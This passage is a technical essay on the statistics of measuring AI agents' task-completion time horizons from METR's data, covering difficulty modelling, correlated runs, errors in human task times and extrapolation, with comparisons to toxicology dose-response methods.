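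In the example, agent A succeeds half the time on the website task, which has average difficulty. Its average over the three tasks is also 50%, because the easy task raises the average as much as the hard one lowers it. Agent B succeeds 80% of the time on the website task but averages only 66%, because its success rate can be at most 20 percentage points higher on the easy task and is 60 points lower on the hard one. To average 80% over tasks with this spread of difficulty, an agent would need to succeed about 93% of the time on the task of average difficulty, so the tasks would have to be shorter. The two definitions therefore give the same 50% horizon if difficulties are spread symmetrically around their average, but the marginal 80% horizon is shorter than the typical one.

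For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes. METR's original figure was around 15 minutes, which Moss took to be a typical horizon. Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice and concluded that METR was overstating 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten.

Kwa replied under Moss's post that METR's method comes closer to measuring marginal success. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the results near one hour already include the easy, average and hard one-hour tasks in the suite. METR never calculates the average difficulty for a given length, so its method cannot identify the typical task. Barry agreed and added that when a statistical model has no separate term for difficulty, the spread in difficulty makes the fitted curve shallower. For the strongest agent in the analysis, which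 Kwa thought was Claude Opus 4.5, Moss's typical 80% horizon was about 110 minutes and the marginal one was about 5 minutes, compared with 42 minutes for METR's.

Barry had also built a Bayesian model that calculated marginal horizons. For recent agents, its 80% horizons were about twice as long as METR's, though mostly within the uncertainty. Barry suspected that this differed from Moss's result because METR had guessed some of the human times instead of measuring them. Moss used a single spread for all tasks, so errors in the guessed times counted as differences in difficulty. Those errors would widen the spread, which shortens the marginal 80% horizon. Barry remembered hearing that only about 60% of the guesses were within a factor of three of the measured time, among tasks that had both. Barry's model treated tasks with guessed times and tasks with measured times separately, and defined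 horizons only for the measured ones.

Guessed times are probably not the whole explanation, because even Moss's spread is too small to produce such a short horizon. Suppose Claude 3.7 Sonnet's typical success is 80% at 21.1 minutes and 50% at one hour, roughly METR's estimate of its 50% horizon. If difficulties are normally distributed and one standard deviation is a factor of 4.7, the marginal 80% horizon is about 11 minutes, which is fairly close to METR's 15 minutes and far from Moss's 0.8. Even if the typical curve went straight from certain success to certain failure, the same spread would make the marginal 80% horizon only about 3.7 times shorter than the typical one, whereas Moss's two figures differ by a factor of 26. Variation in discrimination may account for some of the rest, since a marginal horizon also averages over it.

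Moss conceded that it was wrong to describe METR's approach as typical, but doubted that it measured marginal success either, because METR never explicitly averages over the differences between tasks. Moss also accepted that guessed times would explain why the marginal horizons were so short. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, later added a separate layer for errors in human times, as Moss had suggested. Widening the assumed error of the guesses to match Barry's 60% figure changed little.

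Kwa and Barry have the stronger argument. METR's 80% horizons may well be wrong, but Barry's results and most of the other curves Barry later fitted suggest that they are too short. Moss's wider spread could still suit someone who can only guess how long a job would take, because the error in that guess is part of their uncertainty about whether the agent will succeed.

### Converting time into difficulty

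Nguyen and Fithian took up the problem in October 2026. They started from the shared-slope curve and relaxed its assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of length. Their first model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Each agent has its own α, but all agents share β and the function f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI. The function is a monotone spline, a smooth curve that is made of joined polynomial pieces and never falls as tasks get longer. An agent's 50% horizon is the length at which f(log₂ t) equals α/β.

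Barry had already tried fitting a separate monotone spline to each agent's results, but these did not beat the shared-slope curve. Nguyen and Fithian think they probably fell short because they were fitted separately. A shared spline uses all 26 agents' results to estimate the shape of f.

Their second model is a version of the Rasch model in which a task's difficulty is

d = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

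All the tasks in a family share the family effect, so if crosswords are harder for AI than their length suggests, the model can raise the difficulty of every crossword together. The family effect replaces METR's rule of thumb for reducing the weight of large families. The typical sizes of the family and task effects can vary with task length, and another term allows for repeated runs of one task agreeing more often than independent runs would. Nguyen and Fithian average over both effects to get a success curve, so their horizons are marginal.

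An evaluator could also do this more simply by fitting a Rasch model without task lengths and then fitting a spline to the estimated difficulties. Nguyen and Fithian found that this did nearly as well as their two models.

### Scoring a horizon directly

Forecasters compare statistical models with proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to whoever states the true probability. The squared error and log-likelihood that Barry used are both proper, but they evaluate the whole success curve. Someone who cares only about the 50% horizon needs a rule that scores that one number.

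Nguyen and Fithian use a rule that works for any success level q. For each run on a task that the statistical model did not see:

- a failure on a task shorter than the q-horizon costs q
- a success on a task longer than the q-horizon costs 1 − q
- any other result costs nothing

Suppose the agent's true success rate on tasks of some length is p. The expected loss per run is q(1 − p) if the estimated horizon is longer than those tasks and (1 − q)p if it is shorter. The first loss is smaller exactly when p is greater than q. The horizon with the lowest expected loss is therefore longer than every task on which the agent's success rate is above q and shorter than every task on which it is below q, which makes it the true q-horizon.

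Suppose an agent attempts ten tasks at each of four lengths. It passes nine at 15 minutes, seven at one hour, four at four hours and two at 16 hours. The table gives the total loss for several candidate horizons, where lower is better.

| Candidate | Failures on shorter tasks | Successes on longer tasks | Cost as 50% horizon | Cost as 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0 | 22 | 11 | 4.4 |
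| 30 minutes | 1 | 13 | 7 | 3.4 |
| 2 hours | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4.4 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 2 | 6 | 8.4 |

The best 50% horizon is two hours, and the best 80% horizon is 30 minutes. But a 50% horizon of 70 minutes would score the same as one of two hours, because no task has a length between the two. For the same reason, the rule is almost useless for a saturated suite. If no task is longer than 30 hours, horizons of 40 hours and 4,000 hours get the same score.

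Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. They scored the predictions by log score, squared error, and the horizon score at 50% and at 80%. Because the horizon score is noisy at any single level, they averaged it over levels up to five percentage points away. They calculated each score with three sets of weights: equal weight for every task, equal weight for every family, and METR's compromise between the two. Both of their models beat the shared-slope curve on all twelve measures.

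The new models do better on all twelve scores, but this is weaker evidence than twelve independent results would be, because the scores all come from the same runs and the squared error is twice the average of the horizon scores over all values of q. For most individual agents, the uncertainty is too large to tell whether the new models predict better, and the evidence is persuasive only when the agents are pooled. The improvement also appears mainly at success levels above 40%, so it does little to support new estimates of 10% horizons.

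### What a flat stretch does to a doubling

The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so METR's half-hour tasks are on average only slightly harder for AI than its two-minute tasks. Length still predicts difficulty well over the whole suite.

The flat stretch makes some doublings of the horizon much easier than others. Nguyen and Fithian point out that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes takes a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Suppose, for illustration, that difficulty rises only a fifth as fast per doubling of length inside the stretch as outside it. An agent improving at a pace that elsewhere doubles its horizon every seven months would then go from 2 to 30 minutes in five or six months, rather than more than two years.

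Horizons in this range are also hard to estimate, because a slope one-fifth as steep makes the standard error of the log horizon five times as large. A few different results can move the horizon a long way while the agent's estimated ability changes little. This may partly explain why METR's estimate for one version of GPT-4 more than halved when the task suite changed.

It isn't clear whether the flat stretch reflects something general about AI. It begins soon after the suite switches from single-step tasks of up to 30 seconds to the longer HCAST tasks, so it may partly reflect how METR put the suite together. *BRIDGE* (2026) fitted an item-response model with task discriminations to several benchmarks and found that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Moss also saw little curvature in METR's data. A straight line describes the whole range well, which is compatible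 with a flat stretch in the middle, but other task suites may not have a flat stretch.

*BRIDGE* also uses the straight line in reverse, to infer how long people would take on new benchmarks from how well AI does on them. This could avoid weeks of timing people on long tasks, but on Moss's figures, one standard deviation of unexplained difficulty would make the inferred length of a single task wrong by a factor of 4.7. The error would be even larger within a flat stretch, where tasks of very different lengths have almost the same difficulty.

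### Little change at the frontier

Much of the improvement in Nguyen and Fithian's scores comes from agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. The shared-slope curve fits these agents badly because it has to run straight through the flat stretch. Some of the agents' new 50% horizons fall outside METR's original 95% intervals.

For the strongest agents, the shared-slope model and both new models produce nearly the same success curves. Sharing a slope cuts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 8.4, and separating difficulty from length then changes it very little. The horizon score provides only weak evidence about which figure is better, because only tasks between 8.4 and 12 hours long affect the comparison. Separating difficulty from length therefore mostly improves estimates for agents that are no longer at the frontier.

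Nguyen and Fithian also set aside several questions about the tasks by assuming that METR's tasks represent real work, that one ability and one difficulty are enough to describe each result, and that METR measured human times well. They see no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising linearly on tasks longer than the current ones. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues has appendices on estimating difficulty and on time-horizon diagnostics, so METR is working on at least some of these problems.

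Nguyen and Fithian's most surprising finding is that the item-response model's estimates of agents' abilities, α, closely match METR's horizons, even though α is not in units of time. They rescaled the abilities with two constants to fit the logarithms of METR's horizons as closely as possible. The fit had an R² of 0.996, meaning that the abilities account for 99.6% of the variation in the log horizons. If the horizons were spread evenly from 4 minutes to 16 hours, a typical discrepancy would be only about 10%. The abilities match METR's horizons more closely than the item-response model's own horizons do.

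This can happen because METR's straight-line fit uses an agent's results on all tasks, and the flat stretch covers only part of the suite. α/β therefore comes out nearly the same whether or not f bends. The item-response model then converts α/β back into time through the bent f, which changes the horizons of agents in the flat stretch. METR's method in effect skips that conversion, so its chart shows ability very well, even where the labels in minutes and hours are wrong.

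### Whether any scale has equal steps

Even if METR's chart shows ability, its straight upward line doesn't prove that AI is improving at a steady rate, because the steps on an ability scale are equal only by convention. Suppose a third agent in the earlier example has an ability of 16. The steps from 1 to 4 and from 4 to 16 are equal on the logarithmic scale, but on the original scale the second step is four times as large. Both scales predict the same success rate for every agent on every task, so no data could show which is right.

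An analyst can stretch or squeeze the ability and difficulty scales in any way that preserves their order, then change the success formula to compensate. The Stanford AIMS Lab chapter lists this freedom among the caveats to measuring AI with the Rasch model. Even if everyone agreed to use log-odds, equal steps on that scale for METR's tasks need not be equal steps in a broader ability, such as software engineering.

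Measuring capability in hours has the same problem. Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 of about 12. If capability were proportional to the horizon, the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. Human times may also exaggerate differences in skill. METR's contractors took up to 18 times as long as its maintainers on the same issues, but that does not make the maintainers 18 times as capable. If the time people need rises exponentially with difficulty, steady gains in the difficulty of tasks AI can complete would look exponential when measured in human time.

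This is a strong objection to claims that one agent is "twice as capable" as another, or that progress is speeding up because the horizon is doubling faster. It is a much weaker objection to the horizon itself, because the length at which an agent succeeds half the time stays the same however an analyst stretches the difficulty scale. Toxicologists could likewise state the LD50 in milligrams without a scale on which equal steps meant equal harm.

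Nguyen and Fithian suggest another chart that avoids some of these difficulties. It shows how the success rate at each of several fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, has changed as developers released new agents. In the flat stretch, the lines for 4 and 15 minutes run close together, which shows that moving from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one was a small step. The chart would be especially useful for strong agents, because METR's suite has enough tasks of around an hour to measure an agent's success at that length, even if the agent's 50% horizon is longer than nearly every task in the suite.

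## How many independent observations there are, and how well task length is known

A 95% interval is calibrated if its coverage is 95%. Whatever curve an evaluator fits, calibration also depends on how many independent observations went into the fit and whether the recorded task lengths are right. The interval will be too narrow if the evaluator overcounts the independent observations, and it may be in the wrong place if the lengths are wrong.

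### What six runs are worth

An agent's runs at a given task usually all succeed or all fail. Nguyen and Fithian found this for 83% of agent-task pairs in METR's data. If runs were independent and the fitted curve gave the right probabilities, the figure would be about 60%. It would be that high because many tasks are so easy or so hard for a given agent that mixed results are unlikely.

The discrepancy is much larger for tasks near an agent's horizon. If each run of such a task were a coin flip, six runs would all agree only 3% of the time, but in METR's results for GPT-5, they all agreed on about two-thirds of these tasks.

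Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of an agent at the same task. If one run has variance v, the total number of successes in n runs has variance nv + n(n − 1)ρv. Dividing by nv, the variance under independence, gives the design effect:

1 + (n − 1)ρ

With six runs per task and an illustrative ρ of 0.8, the design effect is 5. METR's 228 tasks then give 1,368 runs, which carry as much information as about 274 independent runs.

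| Runs per task | Total runs | Equivalent independent runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 228 | 228 |
| 2 | 456 | 253 |
| 3 | 684 | 263 |
| 6 | 1,368 | 274 |
| 20 | 4,560 | 281 |
| No limit | – | 285 |

The five extra runs on each task, 1,140 in all, add about as much precision as one run on each of 46 new tasks. METR could stop at two or three runs per task and lose very little precision.

Applying a textbook formula to all 1,368 runs would give standard errors that are too small by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. A nominal 95% interval would then contain the true horizon only about 62% of the time. In the earlier 12-hour example, the Fieller interval of 5.3 to 56 hours would wrongly narrow to about 8 to 21 hours.

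### Litters

Toxicologists had this problem with unborn animals. To find out whether a chemical causes birth defects, they dose pregnant females and count the affected fetuses. Fetuses in one litter share a mother, and she is the animal that received the dose, so twenty litters of ten are not two hundred independent animals. In 1975 the statistician D. A. Williams proposed giving each litter its own probability of response, drawn from a beta distribution. The number of affected fetuses in a litter then follows a beta-binomial distribution. If the average probability is μ, its variance is

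nμ(1 − μ)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

which is the ordinary binomial variance multiplied by the design effect.

This part of bioassay applies to agents almost unchanged, with tasks in place of mothers and runs in place of their litters. The beta-binomial distribution also gives a rough estimate of ρ, because it predicts how often all runs of a task have the same outcome. At a success rate of 50% and a ρ of 0.7, all six runs of a task succeed or all six fail 66% of the time, close to the two-thirds reported for GPT-5. A ρ of 0.8 is therefore slightly high for that agent.

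Barry's beta-binomial curve for METR, one of the eleven alternatives, set ρ at only 0.1. At that value, six runs of a task with even odds of success would all succeed or all fail about 9% of the time, so the curve allowed for much less correlation than GPT-5's results show. Nguyen and Fithian estimated their correlation from the data, but it isn't comparable with the 0.7 because it covers only what remains after each task is given its own difficulty.

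Language models also give correlated ratings when they judge the same item repeatedly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate the same items ten times and found correlations between 0.50 and 0.93, depending on the model and the prompt. Ten ratings therefore carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. The correlation did not vary noticeably with model size.

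*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) treats a high correlation as a sign that an agent is consistent. It advises developers who are replacing one component of a system to trust a gain in accuracy only if the correlation also rises. A developer may well prefer a component that fails on the same queries every time, but this consistency makes reruns less useful for estimating a horizon.

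### Families of tasks

Tasks in one family also resemble each other, which reduces the information further. If a family has m tasks and runs at different tasks in it have a correlation of κ, the design effect becomes

1 + (n − 1)ρ + n(m − 1)κ

METR's tasks fall into 79 families, with an average of about three tasks each. If κ were 0.3, the design effect for a family of three would be 8.6, and the 1,368 runs would carry about as much information as 159 independent runs. Some families have as many as 20 tasks, and their design effect would be larger.

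Fortunately, an evaluator can get a valid Fieller interval without estimating either correlation. The formula needs only the variances of the fitted height a and slope b and their covariance, and a cluster-robust calculation takes all three from how the families actually scatter around the curve. Let xᵢ be the base-2 logarithm of the length of task i, pᵢ the fitted success rate, rᵢ the observed success rate minus pᵢ, and wᵢ the task's weight. With zᵢ = (1, −xᵢ), each family f has a score

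s_f = Σ wᵢrᵢzᵢ, summed over the tasks in the family

and the covariance matrix of a and b is

A⁻¹ (Σ s_f s_fᵀ) A⁻¹, where A = Σ wᵢpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)zᵢzᵢᵀ

The calculation adds up the residuals within a family before squaring them. The variance is therefore larger when an agent does unexpectedly well on every crossword than when it does unexpectedly well on some and badly on others, because residuals of opposite sign partly cancel. All the runs at a task go into a single rᵢ, so repeated runs need no separate treatment.

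Finney's adjustment for the ethylene oxide test was a simpler version that multiplied every variance by the same factor. The robust version allows long tasks to be more erratic than short ones, but it needs many families. With 79, the multiplier of 1.96 in Fieller's formula should rise only to 1.99. But a strong agent passes every task in most families, and those families contribute almost no information. If ten families supply most of the information, a multiplier of about 2.26 is more appropriate, and even that may not be enough, because robust variances tend to be too small with few clusters.

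### What METR's bootstrap covers

METR's hierarchical bootstrap already allows for both kinds of correlation, and it doesn't require normally distributed estimates. In a note for METR, Kwa wrote of the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.5 that "we mean those error bars". Classical intervals computed with the wrong number of observations would be much worse.

The bootstrap is less reliable at the top of the range. Each resample has a 37% chance of missing any particular family. If an agent's only failures on long tasks came from three families, about one resample in 20 would contain none of the three. With no failures on long tasks, those resamples would have almost nothing to bring the curve down to 50%, so their horizons would be extremely long. The top 2.5% of resamples determine the upper limit, so that limit would depend on how the curve extrapolates beyond the data. Resampling also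 understates the variance when few families matter, by about a fifth when there are five.

A different flaw makes the intervals too wide. The differences between families already include chance variation from the tasks and runs in each family, so resampling tasks and runs within families counts some of that variation twice. With three tasks per family and the correlations used above, the interval would be about 13% too wide on a logarithmic scale. Resampling only whole families would avoid this. The two flaws have opposite effects, and it isn't obvious which is larger for an agent like Claude Opus 4.6.

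METR published estimates for seven agents on both its old and new task suites, which provides a rough check on real agents. Six of the new estimates lie inside the old 95% intervals. The exception is a version of GPT-4, whose new horizon of 3.6 minutes is just below the old interval of 4.0 to 16.1 minutes. The suites share 155 tasks, so even one miss is a little surprising. But all seven agents faced the same change of tasks, so this is closer to one test than to seven. The old intervals come from resampling the old tasks, so they also can't account for the slight shift in difficulty that METR suspects.

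It also cannot account for anything that affects a whole evaluation at once. When METR moved to new software for running agents, it tested five agents on the original tasks with both systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while o3's fell from 94 to 78. Much of this difference could be chance, but a task-by-task comparison showed that o3 and GPT-4o did significantly better on the old system. METR thinks the old system's prompts and tools may have suited them better. An LD50 can similarly differ between two laboratories even if each has used many litters.

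Runs that start at about the same time might also share temporary problems, such as a broken server. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) compared pairs of runs from the same batch with pairs from different batches and found no extra agreement within batches. The estimated extra correlation in the newer suite was −0.04, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.09. The test was weak and would have detected a true extra correlation of 0.1 at most 13% of the time. Extra agreement among runs of the same task would have little effect on the width of METR's intervals, because resampling whole tasks already allows for it, but a fault that hit many tasks at about the same time would be more serious.

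### Two kinds of error in task length

Errors in task length can bias the horizon as well as making it less certain. How much depends on the kind of error.

With classical error, the recorded value scatters around the true one. A toxicologist who measures the concentration of a poison in blood with an imprecise instrument makes this kind of error. So does an evaluator who times one person on a task, because that person may be unusually fast or slow.

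With Berkson error, the true value scatters around the recorded one. For example, if a technician sets a pump to 10 milligrams and it delivers a bit more or less each time, the recorded dose is 10 milligrams and the true doses vary around it. An expert's guesses of task length have this kind of error if the tasks guessed at eight hours average eight hours.

Suppose that true lengths are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale with mean μ and variance τ², and that classical error has variance σ². Among tasks with a recorded log length of W, the true log length averages

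μ + λ(W − μ), where λ = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

Since λ is less than 1, tasks that look very long are on average shorter than they look, and tasks that look very short are longer. This stretches the fitted curve away from the middle of the suite, so its slope falls roughly in proportion to λ. The estimated horizon is therefore too long for a strong agent and too short for a weak one. Berkson error doesn't shift the average true length of tasks that look equally long. It only blurs the curve, which makes the slope slightly shallower and leaves the 50% horizon unchanged.

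The table gives an example for an agent with a true horizon of eight hours. The true task lengths are centred on 45 minutes with a standard deviation of three doublings, and one standard deviation of error is a factor of about 2.2.

| Error in task lengths | Slope per doubling | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 8.0 hours | 46 minutes |
| Berkson | 0.40 | 8.0 hours | 42 minutes |
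| Classical | 0.35 | 11.2 hours | 42 minutes |

Both kinds of error shorten the 80% horizon slightly, but only classical error inflates the 50% horizon, here by 40%.

### How noisy the lengths are

Barry measured the noise in task lengths for METR, using tasks that several people had completed and tasks that had both an expert's estimate and a later timing. About 80% of single human attempts fell within a factor of three of the task's true length, and about 80% of estimates fell within a factor of four. The average of four successful attempts should fall within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length 80% of the time.

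Long tasks rarely get four successful attempts. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR has timed people on only 5, compared with 6 in the original suite. Task lengths are therefore least reliable in the range where the strongest agents' horizons fall.

METR's intervals already include some of this noise, because resampling the tasks captures the scatter it causes. For example, a six-hour task wrongly recorded as two hours looks unusually hard for its length. At a slope of 0.6, errors as large as those in the estimates would account for only about a seventh of the variance in how hard tasks are for their recorded length. This helps explain why the uncertainty in human times widened ErnestScribbler's intervals by only 14%.

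Errors that all tasks share are more harmful. According to ErnestScribbler, if METR's professionals were, as a group, faster or slower than the people they represent by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28–47%. Neither change affects the growth rate much, because each moves all the agents together. Assigning stronger people to harder tasks would make long tasks look too short and could also distort the growth rate, but ErnestScribbler could not test this effect.

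### Subtracting noise with SIMEX

Nobody can remove the errors from recorded lengths, but anyone can add more and see what happens. The method called SIMEX, short for simulation and extrapolation, uses the effect of added noise to estimate what the result would have been without any. Barry applied it for METR as follows:

1. Multiply every task length by a random factor. At noise level 1, the added noise has the same variance as the noise already in the data. The standard deviation of the factor's logarithm is 0.78/√n for a task with n successful timings and 1.05 for an estimated one. Single-step tasks stay unchanged.
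2. Refit the curve, and repeat this 200 times at each of several noise levels.
3. Fit an exponential curve to the way the horizon changes with the noise level.
4. Extend that curve back to level −1, where the noise should be gone.

This adjustment lowered the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by 36%, from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. It made little difference to the 50% horizons of agents before Opus 4.5. With a shared slope, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, while the estimates from the capped logistic and Weibull curves fell by more than a third, to about seven hours. The choice of curve therefore matters much less after the adjustment. The shared slope appears to have avoided most of the problem from the start, which is another reason to prefer it, besides its better predictions.

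The 36% figure is very uncertain. Doubling the noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it, and Barry could not rule out a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%. A cruder check counted every task longer than eight hours as eight hours long, which lowered recent agents' 50% horizons by 10–15%. Some agents still had horizons above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated task lengths can't fully explain the long horizons.

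SIMEX also assumes classical error. In the example with a true horizon of eight hours, classical error raises the estimate to 11.2 hours, and SIMEX brings it back to 8.0. With Berkson error the estimate is already correct, but the noise SIMEX adds is classical and still raises it, so SIMEX would wrongly lower the estimate from 8.0 hours to 5.7. Zhao makes the same point about a different quantity estimated from METR's data: a horizon curve's response to added noise does not show which kind of error was already present.

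Most of the long tasks have estimated lengths, so the kind of error could matter a lot. The error in timed lengths is probably close to classical, but the error in estimates could be classical, Berkson or a mixture. METR could find out more from the tasks that have both an estimate and timings. If tasks with high estimates usually took less time than estimated, the error would be at least partly classical. If the high estimates were right on average, it would be closer to Berkson. Few of the tasks with both are very long, though, and the ones that people managed to finish may not be typical.

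Until someone settles this, applying a 36% correction seems overconfident, but so does ignoring the problem. If the adjusted figure for Opus 4.6 and the width of METR's interval (5.3 to 66 hours) are both right, an interval centred the way METR's is would contain the true horizon about 89% of the time instead of 95%. The loss is fairly small because the interval is so wide. If METR halved the width by adding tasks with equally unreliable lengths, coverage would fall to about 71%. Timing people on the existing long tasks may therefore be as useful as building new ones, even though it would narrow the interval less.

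### A simulation that would settle it

An evaluator can use a simulation to check how often an interval contains the true horizon, which is unknown for real data. The evaluator would choose a success curve, generate suites from it, apply each method as if the curve were unknown, and count how often each method's interval contained the curve's true horizon.

The simulated suite would need the difficult features of the real one. It should have about 79 families of one to 20 tasks each, with only 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the whole suite. Runs at the same task should agree as often as METR's do. Most long tasks should have estimated lengths, with classical error in some versions of the suite and Berkson error in others. The agents should include one with a horizon in the middle of the suite's range of task lengths, one near 12 hours and one beyond the longest task. Some of the true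 curves should have a flat stretch like the one Nguyen and Fithian found, because otherwise a method that works only when the logistic curve is correct would look better than it is.

The comparison would include Fieller's interval with and without the cluster-robust variance, the profile-likelihood interval, METR's bootstrap, and a bootstrap that resamples only families. The evaluator should try each method with separate and shared slopes, and with and without SIMEX. Misses above and below the interval should be counted separately, because an error in task length would put most of them on one side. The evaluator should also consider the interval's width and how often it has no upper limit, since an interval that contains every possible length never misses but isn't informative.

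Simulating around 2,000 suites would be enough to estimate a coverage of 95% to within about one percentage point. With 1,000 bootstrap resamples per suite, each agent and scenario would require two million logistic fits, about seven times as many as METR's whole published analysis. The fits are small, so running them would take trivial resources compared with building even a few long tasks.

No published study appears to have done this for the horizon. The closest is a small check by Zhao, who simulated results on the task lengths that two real agents had faced. Zhao then bootstrapped a parameter describing how the risk of failure changes during a task, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 88% to 95% of simulations. With only 40 simulations per setting, a well-calibrated method could produce 88% by chance. Zhao does not present the check as a guarantee. The simulated data also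 came from Zhao's own statistical model, in which every task length is exact.

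## Whether a fitted curve can be trusted far from the median

A well-calibrated interval for the 50% horizon doesn't show how an agent does on much shorter or longer tasks. Someone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs the task length at which it succeeds 99% of the time, while someone worried about rare successes on very long tasks needs the length at which it succeeds 10% of the time. METR's logit curve gives both lengths, but other curves that fit the same results about as well give different ones.

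### Three curves through the same two points

Take the worked example again, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. A Weibull curve has the success rate

p(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale and κ the shape. Like the logit and probit curves it has two adjustable numbers, so all three can pass exactly through both points.

| Curve | 99% horizon | Success at 4 hours | Success at 30 hours | 10% horizon |
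|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 19 seconds | 66% | 37% | 480 hours |
| Probit | 69 seconds | 65% | 37% | 420 hours |
| Weibull | 7 seconds | 67% | 34% | 140 hours |

The longest tasks in the suite behind these figures take 30 hours. Between 70 minutes and 30 hours, the logit and Weibull curves differ by at most about three percentage points. An evaluator would need more than a thousand independent 30-hour tasks to distinguish the logit curve's 37% from the Weibull's 34%. At 140 hours the predictions are 19% and 10%, so about 80 tasks would be enough, but they would require about 11,000 hours of human work.

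Short tasks take few resources to run, but agents rarely fail them. On 19-second tasks, the logit curve predicts a 1% failure rate and the Weibull curve predicts 1.6%. Telling those rates apart would again take about a thousand tasks, but the suite has only 66 single-step tasks.

All three curves also assume that an agent never fails a task that is short enough. Adding a background failure rate of 0.5% to the logit curve cuts the 99% horizon from 19 seconds to about 6. With a background rate of 1% or more, the agent has no 99% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 failed about 2% of its runs on tasks of up to four minutes, so it may not have one.

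The slope matters as much as the type of curve. The shared slope puts the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 at 8.4 hours and its 80% horizon at 96 minutes. With that slope, the logit curve has a 99% horizon of about two minutes and a 10% horizon of about 116 hours.

### Extrapolating to low doses

Toxicologists met the same difficulty with carcinogens. Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, proposed calling a dose "virtually safe" if it gave cancer to no more than one animal in 100 million. No experiment could confirm that directly. If 100 mice all stay free of tumours, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5% at the 99% assurance level. Confirming a risk of one in 100 million at that level would take about 460 million tumour-free mice.

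Mantel and Bryan distrusted fitting a curve at high doses and extrapolating it to low doses, because the slope might be shallower there and nobody could check. An interval that allowed for uncertainty in the slope would not solve this problem. In a very large experiment that uncertainty vanishes, but the extrapolation still relies on the slope at high doses. The same objection applies to Fieller's interval for a 99% horizon.

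They suggested extrapolating with a deliberately shallow slope instead. The experimenter starts from the upper confidence limit on the risk at a tested dose and assumes that the risk falls by only one probit for every tenfold cut in dose. With no tumours in 100 mice, the virtually safe dose is 1/8,300 of the dose tested. The method works for a true curve of any shape, provided that its average slope below the tested dose is at least the assumed one. That seemed likely, since poisons typically had slopes of 10 to 50 probits per tenfold change in dose, and antibiotics about 3.

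Mantel and Bryan's slope would be a poor assumption for agents. They chose it to be extremely cautious, but it is steeper than the slope in METR's results. In the 12-hour example, the probit curve falls by only 0.83 probits per tenfold increase in task length.

Even for carcinogens, the rule could fail. In the one-hit model, a single damaging event is enough to start a tumour, and these events occur at random in proportion to the dose d. The chance of a tumour is then

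P(d) = 1 − exp(−λd)

The one-hit curve looks like a probit curve with a slope of 2 around the median but flattens at low doses, so Mantel and Bryan's slope of 1, which looks cautious near the median, can understate how far the dose must be cut. Reducing the risk from 1% to one in 100 million takes a millionfold cut in dose under the one-hit model, but only about a 2,000-fold cut under their rule. Mantel and Bryan warned against using the rule wherever the one-hit model might apply. A later paper, *An improved Mantel-Bryan procedure for 'safety' testing of carcinogens*, handled spontaneous tumours better but kept the slope of 1.

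The multistage model extends the one-hit model to cells that must pass through several stages before they become malignant. It replaces λd with a polynomial in the dose:

P(d) = 1 − exp(−(λ₀ + λ₁d + λ₂d² + … + λₖdᵏ))

If λ₁ is above zero, the linear term dominates at low doses, however sharply the curve bends at high ones. Crump, Hoel and colleagues (1976) gave a more general reason to expect a straight line at low doses. If a carcinogen adds to a process that already causes some cancers, a small dose moves the animal a short way along a curve it is already on, and a short piece of almost any smooth curve is nearly straight. This is the best example of a theory that justifies extrapolation, because it doesn't require a particular curve. It still relies on the biological assumption that the carcinogen adds to the existing process.

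### Twenty-four thousand mice

Researchers also tried to observe low-dose effects directly by using far more animals. *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships* (Idahosa-Taylor, 2012) reviewed the results for the UK Food Standards Agency. In the best-known experiment, the US National Center for Toxicological Research put the carcinogen 2-acetylaminofluorene in the feed of 24,192 female mice at doses of up to 150 parts per million. It became known as the ED01 study because it was designed to find the effective dose for a 1% increase in tumours, whereas ordinary studies could detect increases of 4–6%.

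Liver tumours rose almost in a straight line with dose, while bladder tumours were rare at low doses and then rose steeply. A task force of the Society of Toxicology reanalysed the bladder data and concluded that doses below 60 parts per million had no effect. The original investigators had one pathologist re-examine the tumours and decided that the shape of the curve below 60 parts per million was still uncertain. Purchase and Auton replotted the same results with dose on a logarithmic scale and saw an even clearer threshold, but it disappeared when they put tumour rates on a logarithmic scale as well.

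Knowing part of the mechanism did not settle the shape of the dose-response curve. The carcinogen binds to DNA, and the National Academies' *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) notes that the amount bound seemed to rise linearly with dose in both organs, although tumours rose linearly only in the liver. An experiment on 4,080 rats found a linear response to low doses of nitrosamines. But in another on 40,800 trout, tumours from a different carcinogen fell faster than linearly as the dose fell, and only three of the nine curves the researchers tried fitted the results.

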